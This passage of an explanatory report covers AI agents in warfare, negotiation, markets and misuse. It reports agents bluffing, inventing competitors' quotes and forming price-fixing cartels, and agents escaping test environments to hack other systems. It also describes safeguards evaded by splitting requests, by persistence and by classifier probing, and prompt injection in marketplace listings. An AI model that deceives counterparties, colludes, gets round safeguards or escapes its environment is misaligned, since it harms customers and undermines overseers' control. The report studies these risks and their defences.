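Hegseth had used two different laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. The judge did block the wider punishment, including a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that military contractors do no business with it.

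On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable, took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", and rejected the claim of retaliation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed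 rulings that had sided with the executive. The September ruling stands for now, and the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

### Why human approval can fail

Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare and the UN definition both depend on whether a person makes the decision. But a person can approve a strike without really judging it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

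*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI system, and how competent that source was said to be.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence and how the adviser was described. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI without making them better at noticing its errors.

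The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. Trained soldiers might be more careful, but they would also be tired and under pressure. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews in Iraq relied on their system's mistaken classifications and shot down a British and an American aircraft.

#### Speed

An agent can propose targets faster than people can examine them. If a system proposes 100 targets a day and an officer spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes 33 minutes. At 20 minutes each, it takes 33 hours, or the full working day of at least four officers. A commander who bought the agent to save staff may be reluctant to assign that many officers to review its targets.

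In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published a report by Yuval Abraham about Lavender. Intelligence officers told him that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly confirming that it was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, their approval did little to correct the system's errors. An agent that ranks targets would create the same problem, although Lavender was not a language-model agent.

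#### Deceptive inputs

An enemy also tries to cause errors in the system. In the Red Team's attack tests, none of the models wrote software that could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. In a navigation test, Opus 5's software often detected when the satellite signal disappeared, and about a third of its flights still ended within five metres of the destination. All the models did poorly when a false signal drifted slowly away from the true position.

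Human approval helps against deception only if the approver has other information. If the brigade's agent mistakes a decoy for the radar and shows the commander the photograph labeled "radar", the commander will probably make the same mistake. An intercepted signal from elsewhere, or an analyst who has not seen the agent's conclusion, would be a better check.

### The military case for automation

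Some military tasks leave no time for a person to approve each action. A ship under attack by many missiles may have only seconds to shoot them down, so its crew can do little more than switch the defences on and watch. Jamming creates a similar problem for attack drones when it cuts the video link just before impact. A drone that can't steer itself may then miss and hit something nearby.

Automation could protect civilians in some cases. An agent can check far more images for signs of a school or a hospital than an analyst can, and a more accurate weapon needs a smaller explosive. Automation can also protect drone pilots by letting them work further from the front. Speed is another reason to automate, because an army that takes an hour to choose a target may lose to one that takes a minute.

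These arguments are strongest for intercepting missiles and for guiding a weapon to a target that a person has chosen. They are much weaker for a swarm that searches for people on its own, because deciding whether someone is a fighter is harder than recognising a missile, and better accuracy doesn't help if the swarm has picked the wrong person.

Reliability could weaken human control in another way. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect that once models match skilled people, users will face pressure to treat oversight as a burden. Something similar has already happened with coding agents, whose users used to approve nearly every step and no longer do.

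### Rules on autonomous weapons

#### US Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban them, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

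Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The reviews cover matters such as testing, legality and whether a malfunctioning weapon can be deactivated. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised defences against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive helps explain why the words "any lawful use" mattered so much to Anthropic. A weapon that passed the reviews could lawfully attack without further human approval, so a contract with those words would let the department use Claude in such a weapon.

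#### The UN talks

Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty, JURIST reports.

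The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

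The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The new mandate requires the experts to produce a text, not just hold more discussions, but any member can still block a binding version in 2028. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention would also exclude target lists that an officer approves in seconds, unless it defined meaningful approval.

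## How agents trade and negotiate against opponents

Buyers and sellers are milder opponents than armies because both usually gain from a deal. Suppose the heat-pump manufacturer's agent is buying compressors from a supplier's agent. The supplier can make a compressor for €300, and the manufacturer would pay up to €400. Any price in between leaves both better off, but every extra euro for one comes from the other. Neither agent knows the other's limit, so each has a reason to hide or misrepresent its own.

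*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several ways to exploit this. An agent can bluff, for instance by claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. It can keep its word in small deals and then break it in a large one, much as some models did in simulated crises. It can look for a flaw in the other agent and build a strategy around it. Because each side writes much of what the other reads, a supplier can also put a prompt injection in a product description.

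Recent models do bluff. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller misstated its cost to a GPT-5.1 buyer. Its true cost was below all three of the buyer's offers, so it could have accepted any of them at a profit.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that agents with private information were systematically dishonest but gained nothing from it, partly because they also made softer opening offers and conceded more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score, made the small model Qwen3-8B a stronger but less honest bargainer. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the seller did better, but the two sides' combined gains fell.

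### Buyers and sellers with unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When a weak model sold to a strong one, the price was 7–14% lower than between two strong models. A weak buyer paid a strong seller only 1–2% more than a strong buyer did.

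The paper describes the 7–14% as lost earnings, but that figure is the fall in the sale price. The loss of profit is larger. If a car costs a dealer $20,000 and the sale price drops by 14% from $25,000, the dealer's profit falls by 70%.

Weak buyers also made expensive mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. A payment system could enforce the budget but wouldn't stop an agent from revealing it.

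These models are now old, and no goods changed hands. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained for them without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect.

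People didn't notice the disadvantage, and rated the deals that Opus and Haiku made as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. These participants had seen the results of all four markets side by side, whereas a customer in an ordinary market would see only one. They were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap would be between a consumer and a company.

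### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

A buyer's agent also has to choose whom to deal with, which gives dishonest sellers another opportunity. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase had value for the customer only if it met every requirement, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

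The researchers then had some businesses add invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, or prompt injections to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business.

Agents, even those built on models that resisted manipulation, mostly accepted the first offer they received, at rates from 60% to 100%, and rarely chose the third. An honest business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its price. Accepting the first offer does not harm the customer if the competing offers are practically identical, as the businesses were in a related test of search rankings, but it could do a lot of harm in a real market, where offers differ.

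Raising the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced customers' total benefit, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs tests how agents treat rivals over a longer period. In its Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, and can email one another, trade and send money. Their goal is to make more money than the others. The July 2026 round gave these results:

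| Model | Final balance | Truces broken, all runs | Refunds to customers, six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | 1 | Not reported |

The balances come from TechFeed, and the other figures come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 reached a record balance of $11,182 in competition, but TechFeed says that figure came from a separate test without rivals.

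Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later proposed price floors and dividing up products. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14.

The simulation gave agents little reason to behave well, because complaints to management received an automated reply and had no effect. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol won while paying far more in refunds than Opus 5, so cheating customers wasn't necessary to win.

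Newer models haven't steadily become more honest in these tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and earned less. Fable 5, released soon afterwards, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

### Why punishing a price cut keeps prices high

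GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent cut illustrates why price agreements often collapse. Each member gains by undercutting the others, unless their response makes the cut unprofitable.

Suppose two heat-pump makers each choose a high or a low price every week. The table gives invented weekly profits in thousands of euros, with firm A's profit first.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
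| A charges the high price | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A charges the low price | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

If the firms competed for only one week, both would choose the low price, because it earns more whatever the other firm does. Now suppose they compete indefinitely, and each charges the high price until the other cuts its price, then switches permanently to the low price. A firm that cuts earns 14 instead of 10 in the week it cuts, but 6 instead of 10 in every later week.

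If a firm values each week's profit at a fraction δ of the previous week's, the cut doesn't pay as long as

4 ≤ 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ)

Two competing firms both keep a high price when δ, the weight each puts on next week's profit relative to this week's, is at least 0.5. Most firms value next week's profit almost as much as this week's, so they keep the price high and their customers pay it.

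A short punishment can be enough to deter cheating. Ignoring the small effect of δ, two weeks of low prices cost the cheater 8, which is more than the 4 it gained. But if the other firm takes three weeks to notice, the cheater gains 12, and a two-week punishment is too weak to deter it. Software that checks prices every hour removes most of that delay.

The firms don't need to communicate, because each only needs to follow its own rule. Economists call this tacit collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, note that competition law may not cover it, because the law targets agreements between people.

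### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

In financial markets, traders can collude by trading less. Traders who know that a share is underpriced profit from buying it, but their orders push the price up. If they all buy less, each share they buy earns more. In the standard market model that Tran and Yu use, two colluding traders each order about 25% less than two competing traders and earn 12.5% more.

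Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found in simulations that trading algorithms can reach such profits without agreement, communication or intent. Their traders were reinforcement learners, not language models. They tried different orders and came to favour those that had paid well.

One of the two mechanisms that Dou and colleagues identify resembles the two-firm example. When traders infer from the price that a rival has traded too aggressively, they trade aggressively too, which removes the rival's gain. This works only when there is little random trading, since otherwise traders can't tell whether cheating or chance moved the price.

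The other mechanism is over-pruning. An aggressive order sometimes loses money through bad luck, and the program stops trying such orders before it can learn that they are profitable on average. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade too cautiously, with no punishment involved. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this "artificial stupidity".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the researchers say didn't exist. The objection is fair for over-pruning, where a trader could cheat without any response, but less convincing for the punishment mechanism, which has the same effect as a cartel whatever it is called. Other investors get worse prices in either case.

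### Do language models collude?

In early experiments by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 pricing agents quickly came to charge more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recounts. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because prices among language-model traders may settle above the competitive level without any cooperation, as *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) warns.

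Tran and Yu tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price or trade more aggressively for one period, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two markets. None of the language models punished a rival in the trading market unless told to, and GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. The closest language-model replication of Dou and colleagues' work therefore didn't reproduce the punishment mechanism.

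The results on pricing were more mixed. Among nine models given instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm seeking only current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in just 2 of 8 sessions.

Training can also accidentally teach a model to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a very small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to copy the rival's price. When two copies of the trained model competed, four of nine pairs kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable. The same could happen if competing firms deploy the same model, though the researchers did not test leading models with tools or long negotiations.

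*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that using different models for the sellers didn't always make them less prone to collude. In those experiments, regulatory oversight reduced collusion and pressure to make more profit increased it. What agents write isn't a reliable sign of what they'll do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but other models that wrote about price wars never started one. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that monitoring the models' reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion.

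Most evidence from real markets concerns pricing software rather than language-model agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. This fits the two-firm example, although higher margins don't show whether the software punished price cuts. Most experiments also involve only two firms, and collusion is harder to sustain among more firms.

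### When many agents make the same mistake

Agents can harm a market without colluding if they all react alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. The researchers excluded the part of each order that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were. More capable models behaved more alike, even when they came from different developers.

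Adding agents doesn't average out what they have in common. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance of the remaining part at 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more agents couldn't bring it below 0.010. If the agents were independent, averaging over 100 of them would reduce it to 0.0002. The link with capability is less certain than its statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs in the analysis came from just seven models.

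Similarity between agents can be helpful. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then showed every agent comments claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. When all traders except the market maker were language models, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

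Someone who had bet on a falling price could profit by spreading such comments. The simulation exaggerates the danger, however, because all the agents in a run used the same model and read the same false claims. A real market would also contain investors with other information, who could profit by correcting the price.

This research includes no comparable failure in a real market. Stein raises the possibility of "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw money at once, but judged in early 2026 that such structural risks were mostly theoretical. The lack of cases is weak reassurance because few studies observe agents trading together in live markets, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

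### When delegated bargaining pays

Agents make it easy to ask many sellers about unlisted options and to bargain over low-value items that wouldn't be worth a person's time. In Project Deal, 46% of the participants surveyed said they would pay for such a service. In the Microsoft simulation, the best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses, but they did worse with a more realistic search.

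The benefit also depends on how much delay costs. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain. But they took about three rounds, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average. With the cost of delay included, the agents achieved 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainers.

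An agent also needs accurate information about what its user wants. After a short interview, one Project Deal agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. That mistake is minor in an office market, but an agent that bought the wrong compressor for a factory could stop production.

For a large order, the heat-pump manufacturer could have its agent collect offers until a fixed deadline, so that suppliers gain no advantage by answering first. It could keep its maximum price in the payment system, where the agent can't reveal it, and have an employee check the suppliers' claims before choosing. This would be slower, but the manufacturer would still avoid most of the work of finding and questioning suppliers.

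## How misuse is detected, restricted and regulated

The heat-pump manufacturer can limit what its own agent does, but it cannot control an agent that a rival or a spy sends against it. The developer of the model behind that agent may refuse the request, ban the user or withhold the model. If none of that works, the manufacturer has to defend itself. These measures rely on different information and burden different people.

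| Measure | Information it uses | What it can stop | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The current conversation | Openly harmful requests | Users whose legitimate requests look harmful |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers, often one exchange at a time | Known kinds of dangerous content | Researchers in those fields |
| Account monitoring | Activity across sessions and linked accounts | Campaigns that look harmless piece by piece | Users whose conversations the developer stores and reviews |
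| Identity checks | Documents, payment details, location | Anonymous and resold access | People without accepted documents or in excluded countries |
| Restricted access | The applicant's identity and purpose | Use of the strongest models by strangers | Small organisations and independent researchers |
| Shared warnings | Traces from several companies | Operations spread over several services | Anyone whom one company wrongly reports to the rest |
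| Defences at the target | Activity in the target's own network | Intrusions, whatever model the attacker uses | The target |

### Refusals

Training a model to refuse works best when the request reveals its purpose. In a case Anthropic labels GTG-30006, an Iranian user with free accounts under 16 one-person organisations wanted software for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks and spread them over later sessions. The user still got enough help to build and test surveillance tools. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so it is unknown how much less often Claude refused those requests.

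Similarly, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two units linked to Iran's security agencies, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Such requests can be hard to recognize because a database interface for a secret police force looks much like one for a hospital.

Models can also comply with a request they first refused if the user persists. A user linked to Chinese public security asked for a report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. When the user tried again, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for police control. In a related case, Claude complied across many sessions, and no safeguard intervened.

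Sometimes a conversation contains no evidence of misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions read like an ordinary role-play, and nothing in a conversation showed that customers were paying to talk to software they believed was human. But missing context can't explain the failures in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, where the model's reasoning identified the harm, including when people disclosed a serious illness, and the model stayed in character anyway.

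### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that scans requests and answers for specified kinds of content. The most detailed evidence from 2026 concerns biology. One of Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange about a grant application for high-risk virus research at a military institute, which led the company to investigate the platform behind it. In another case, classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited a researcher working on dangerous bird-flu viruses to its weakest models. The company thinks those models gave mostly clerical help.

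The platform's developer responded by using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented the change as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude still helped edit the written results, which emphasised the functions that the altered viruses had lost.

People also probe classifiers for ways around them. During one distillation campaign, a developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each a different attempt to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A high blocking rate therefore offers limited protection against someone who can keep testing.

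In two other biology cases, the classifiers allowed toxin research by design, because the same work could produce medicines. Anthropic concludes that in such fields a developer needs to know who the user is as well as what the user asks.

### Account monitoring and bans

Monitoring can connect tasks that look harmless separately. It is particularly useful against influence operations, because the developer may see plans and drafts before anything appears in public. It is less useful against procurement. A Russian buyer serving military and civilian customers used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, and Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane by itself.

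Banned users often come back. The Bangladeshi operator who produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts. The platform that served virus researchers regained access within days of its ban, and within weeks its developer was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic therefore looks for behaviour that a returning user is likely to repeat, but it doesn't publish how often this succeeds.

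Bans can also cut off legitimate work. Of the nine accounts linked to the Russian team that designed a drone swarm, eight had done only ordinary freelance jobs. Anthropic says it banned every account it could link to the team. Banning them all is reasonable if the team could have moved the project to another account, but the same policy would be unfair if the accounts were more loosely linked.

### Identity checks and restricted access

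When Anthropic detects signs that access is being resold, or used from countries such as China, Russia and Iran where it doesn't offer its models, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. The check stops casual evasion, but someone who passes it may be selling access to others. One relay account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The criminal actor GTG-50020 used automation to get past identity checks on other companies' services and tricked people into completing genuine checks on its behalf.

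Blocking whole countries is even cruder. It applies equally to an Iranian engineer with a harmless question and a state propagandist, and the propagandists in Anthropic's cases got around it with foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location.

Developers can reserve their strongest models for vetted customers. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 to the general public, and Fable 5, which is generally available, has stricter cyber safeguards than the company's other models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on either model in the nine months it reviewed, which is encouraging but weak evidence that these measures work. Fable 5 was available for less than three of those months, and attackers had little need for it when older models were good enough.

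A more graduated version, known as differential access, would leave low-risk abilities open to everyone and require vetting for riskier ones. Only a few trusted defenders would get the most dangerous abilities, which they could use to test the security of power companies or hospitals. Choosing the defenders is the hard part, because a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for them, while a large security company can easily prove who it is.

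### Warnings between companies

When an operation uses several models, each developer may see only part of it. The dating studio used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for pictures. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities that used both Claude and OpenAI's models.

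Companies already share some warnings. Anthropic found the Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI reported that a banned user had returned to its platform, and it shared its findings on the dating apps with other AI developers and with Apple and Google. To make such sharing routine, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for alerts about agents and a permanent body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which AI developers and cloud companies would share what they observe. Errors would spread through the same channels, so if one company mistook a security tester for an attacker, the tester could lose access to several services at once.

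### Defences at the target

The target's ordinary defences remain useful when the attacker uses a model that nobody supervises. Most intrusions in Anthropic's report relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose defences designed for agents:

- Agents that deal with critical infrastructure would carry a digital identifier that others can verify. Attackers wouldn't volunteer one, but operators could then treat unidentified agents with more suspicion.
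- Decoy systems, called honeypots, would attract attacking agents and record how they behave. Defenders know little about this so far.
- Defenders' own AI systems would sort the growing number of alerts and pick out those that need a person's attention.

All of this costs money, which is a problem for local utilities and hospitals that already struggle with basic security.

### Why a ban doesn't switch off finished software

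In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic believes the user was an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, working with the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings.

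Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses some of these records. The consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement, and it produces a dossier on any phone number without requiring a legal basis. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so the people in those dossiers could be in danger.

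Claude helped write the software, but the finished platform doesn't depend on it, because a language model on local machines writes the dossiers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account ended Claude's help with further design and engineering, but the platform could keep running. A ban on the dating studio was more disruptive because Claude itself was talking to the victims, though the studio could try to replace it. To stop a coding project with a ban, the AI developer has to notice the misuse before the software works. The Yemeni missile group had also already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

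#### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as with the local model in Mali, it can't recall the copies, see what people do with them or stop anyone from training the safeguards away. Refusals may still deter a careless user, but the other measures that depend on the developer no longer apply. CloudSEK learned about Silent Lynx's use of an agent from an exposed server, without a warning from a model developer.

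If an attacker rents computing power, the cloud company may notice the misuse. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that an attacker who runs an open model on private machines is beyond the reach of both the developer and the cloud company. That leaves only the target's defences and ordinary police or intelligence work.

Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can analyse its security logs without sending them to another company, and independent researchers can study the model. In AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so restricting a new closed model may still give defenders about that much time to prepare.

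### Layered defence

No single measure stops a determined attacker, so most proposals combine several. Mittelsteadt and colleagues use four layers:

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous abilities | Protecting model weights, restricted access |
| Defend | Leave attackers fewer weaknesses | Safer code, faster repairs |
| Detect | Find attacking agents | Agent identifiers, honeypots, shared alerts |
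| Disrupt | Interrupt an attack or make it more expensive | Cutting off computing power, money or network connections |

They argue that detection should come first, because defenders can't disrupt an attack they haven't noticed and governments can't tell how serious the threat is without counting attacks. They also think modest improvements in detection could greatly reduce attackers' success.

Small improvements in detection can greatly reduce an intruder's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, and defenders have an independent 2% chance of catching the intruder at each step. The intruder then completes the attack 52% of the time (0.98³²). If the chance of detection rises to 5% a step, this falls to 19%. The calculation assumes that somebody responds in time and that the steps are independent. In practice they aren't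 independent, and an intruder who knows how to avoid one alarm may avoid them all.

Agents could make detection harder by varying their methods, so that traces of one attack don't help identify the next. They could also attack many organisations at once. A national response team that can handle five serious incidents a week would fall behind with fifty, even if it detected them all.

### Whether agents favour attackers or defenders

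The optimistic case is that defenders can use the same abilities as attackers and have better access to the systems they protect. A software company can search its own source code for flaws before it releases a product, and one repair can protect every customer. *The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025) describes agents that continuously search a network for weaknesses, sort alerts and support overstretched security staff.

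Agents have become good at finding and repairing software flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, autonomous systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68%, at an average cost of $152 per task. Reports from outside researchers have improved too. In 2025, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received many false reports written by AI. By April 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, they were receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI tools existed.

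However, a repair protects nobody until organisations install it. One industry report found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after an average of five days. If organisations fixed half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, 94% would still be open after five days, about 22% after four months and about 7% after seven months, roughly the period by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

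The real figures for the slowest organisations are probably worse. A hospital can't shut down medical equipment whenever an update appears, and a small utility may not know which of its machines need one. Finding flaws faster could hurt these organisations, because attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Attackers are also getting faster. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the quickest quarter of attacks stole data four times as fast as a year earlier.

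Agents will therefore probably help large software makers and well-staffed companies first. Defenders could still have the overall advantage in the long run, as Guru and colleagues predict, but only if agents also speed up the testing and installation of updates. Helping hospitals and utilities with that work may do more good than finding many more flaws.

### What the law covers

#### The EU AI Act

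The EU AI Act places its main duties concerning misuse on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including American companies that offer them in Europe. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks to society, and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and developers that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. Under the code, developers must always consider four risks, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation, so it covers hacking agents and large disinformation campaigns.

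Gardhouse and colleagues find the code less suited to agents than to chatbots. The code calls for tests of models with tools and scaffolds, but many of its safeguards work best against a single harmful request, and outside evaluations happen only at set intervals. A long series of harmless-looking steps may therefore get past both. The divided work in GTG-30006 is a good example of this problem.

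Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build products on someone else's model have lighter duties unless the product counts as high-risk, for example because it is used in education or the courts. Providers of high-risk systems will have to make them resistant to manipulation and consider foreseeable misuse, but the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Organisations that use a high-risk system mainly have to follow its instructions and monitor it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these organisations don't have to anticipate new ways someone might hijack an agent. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

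On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. The investigations concern agents that got out of the companies' test environments and hacked other systems, so they address the developers' own conduct rather than misuse by customers. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

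#### American rules

Three US states regulate large AI developers, while the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Rule | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
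| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

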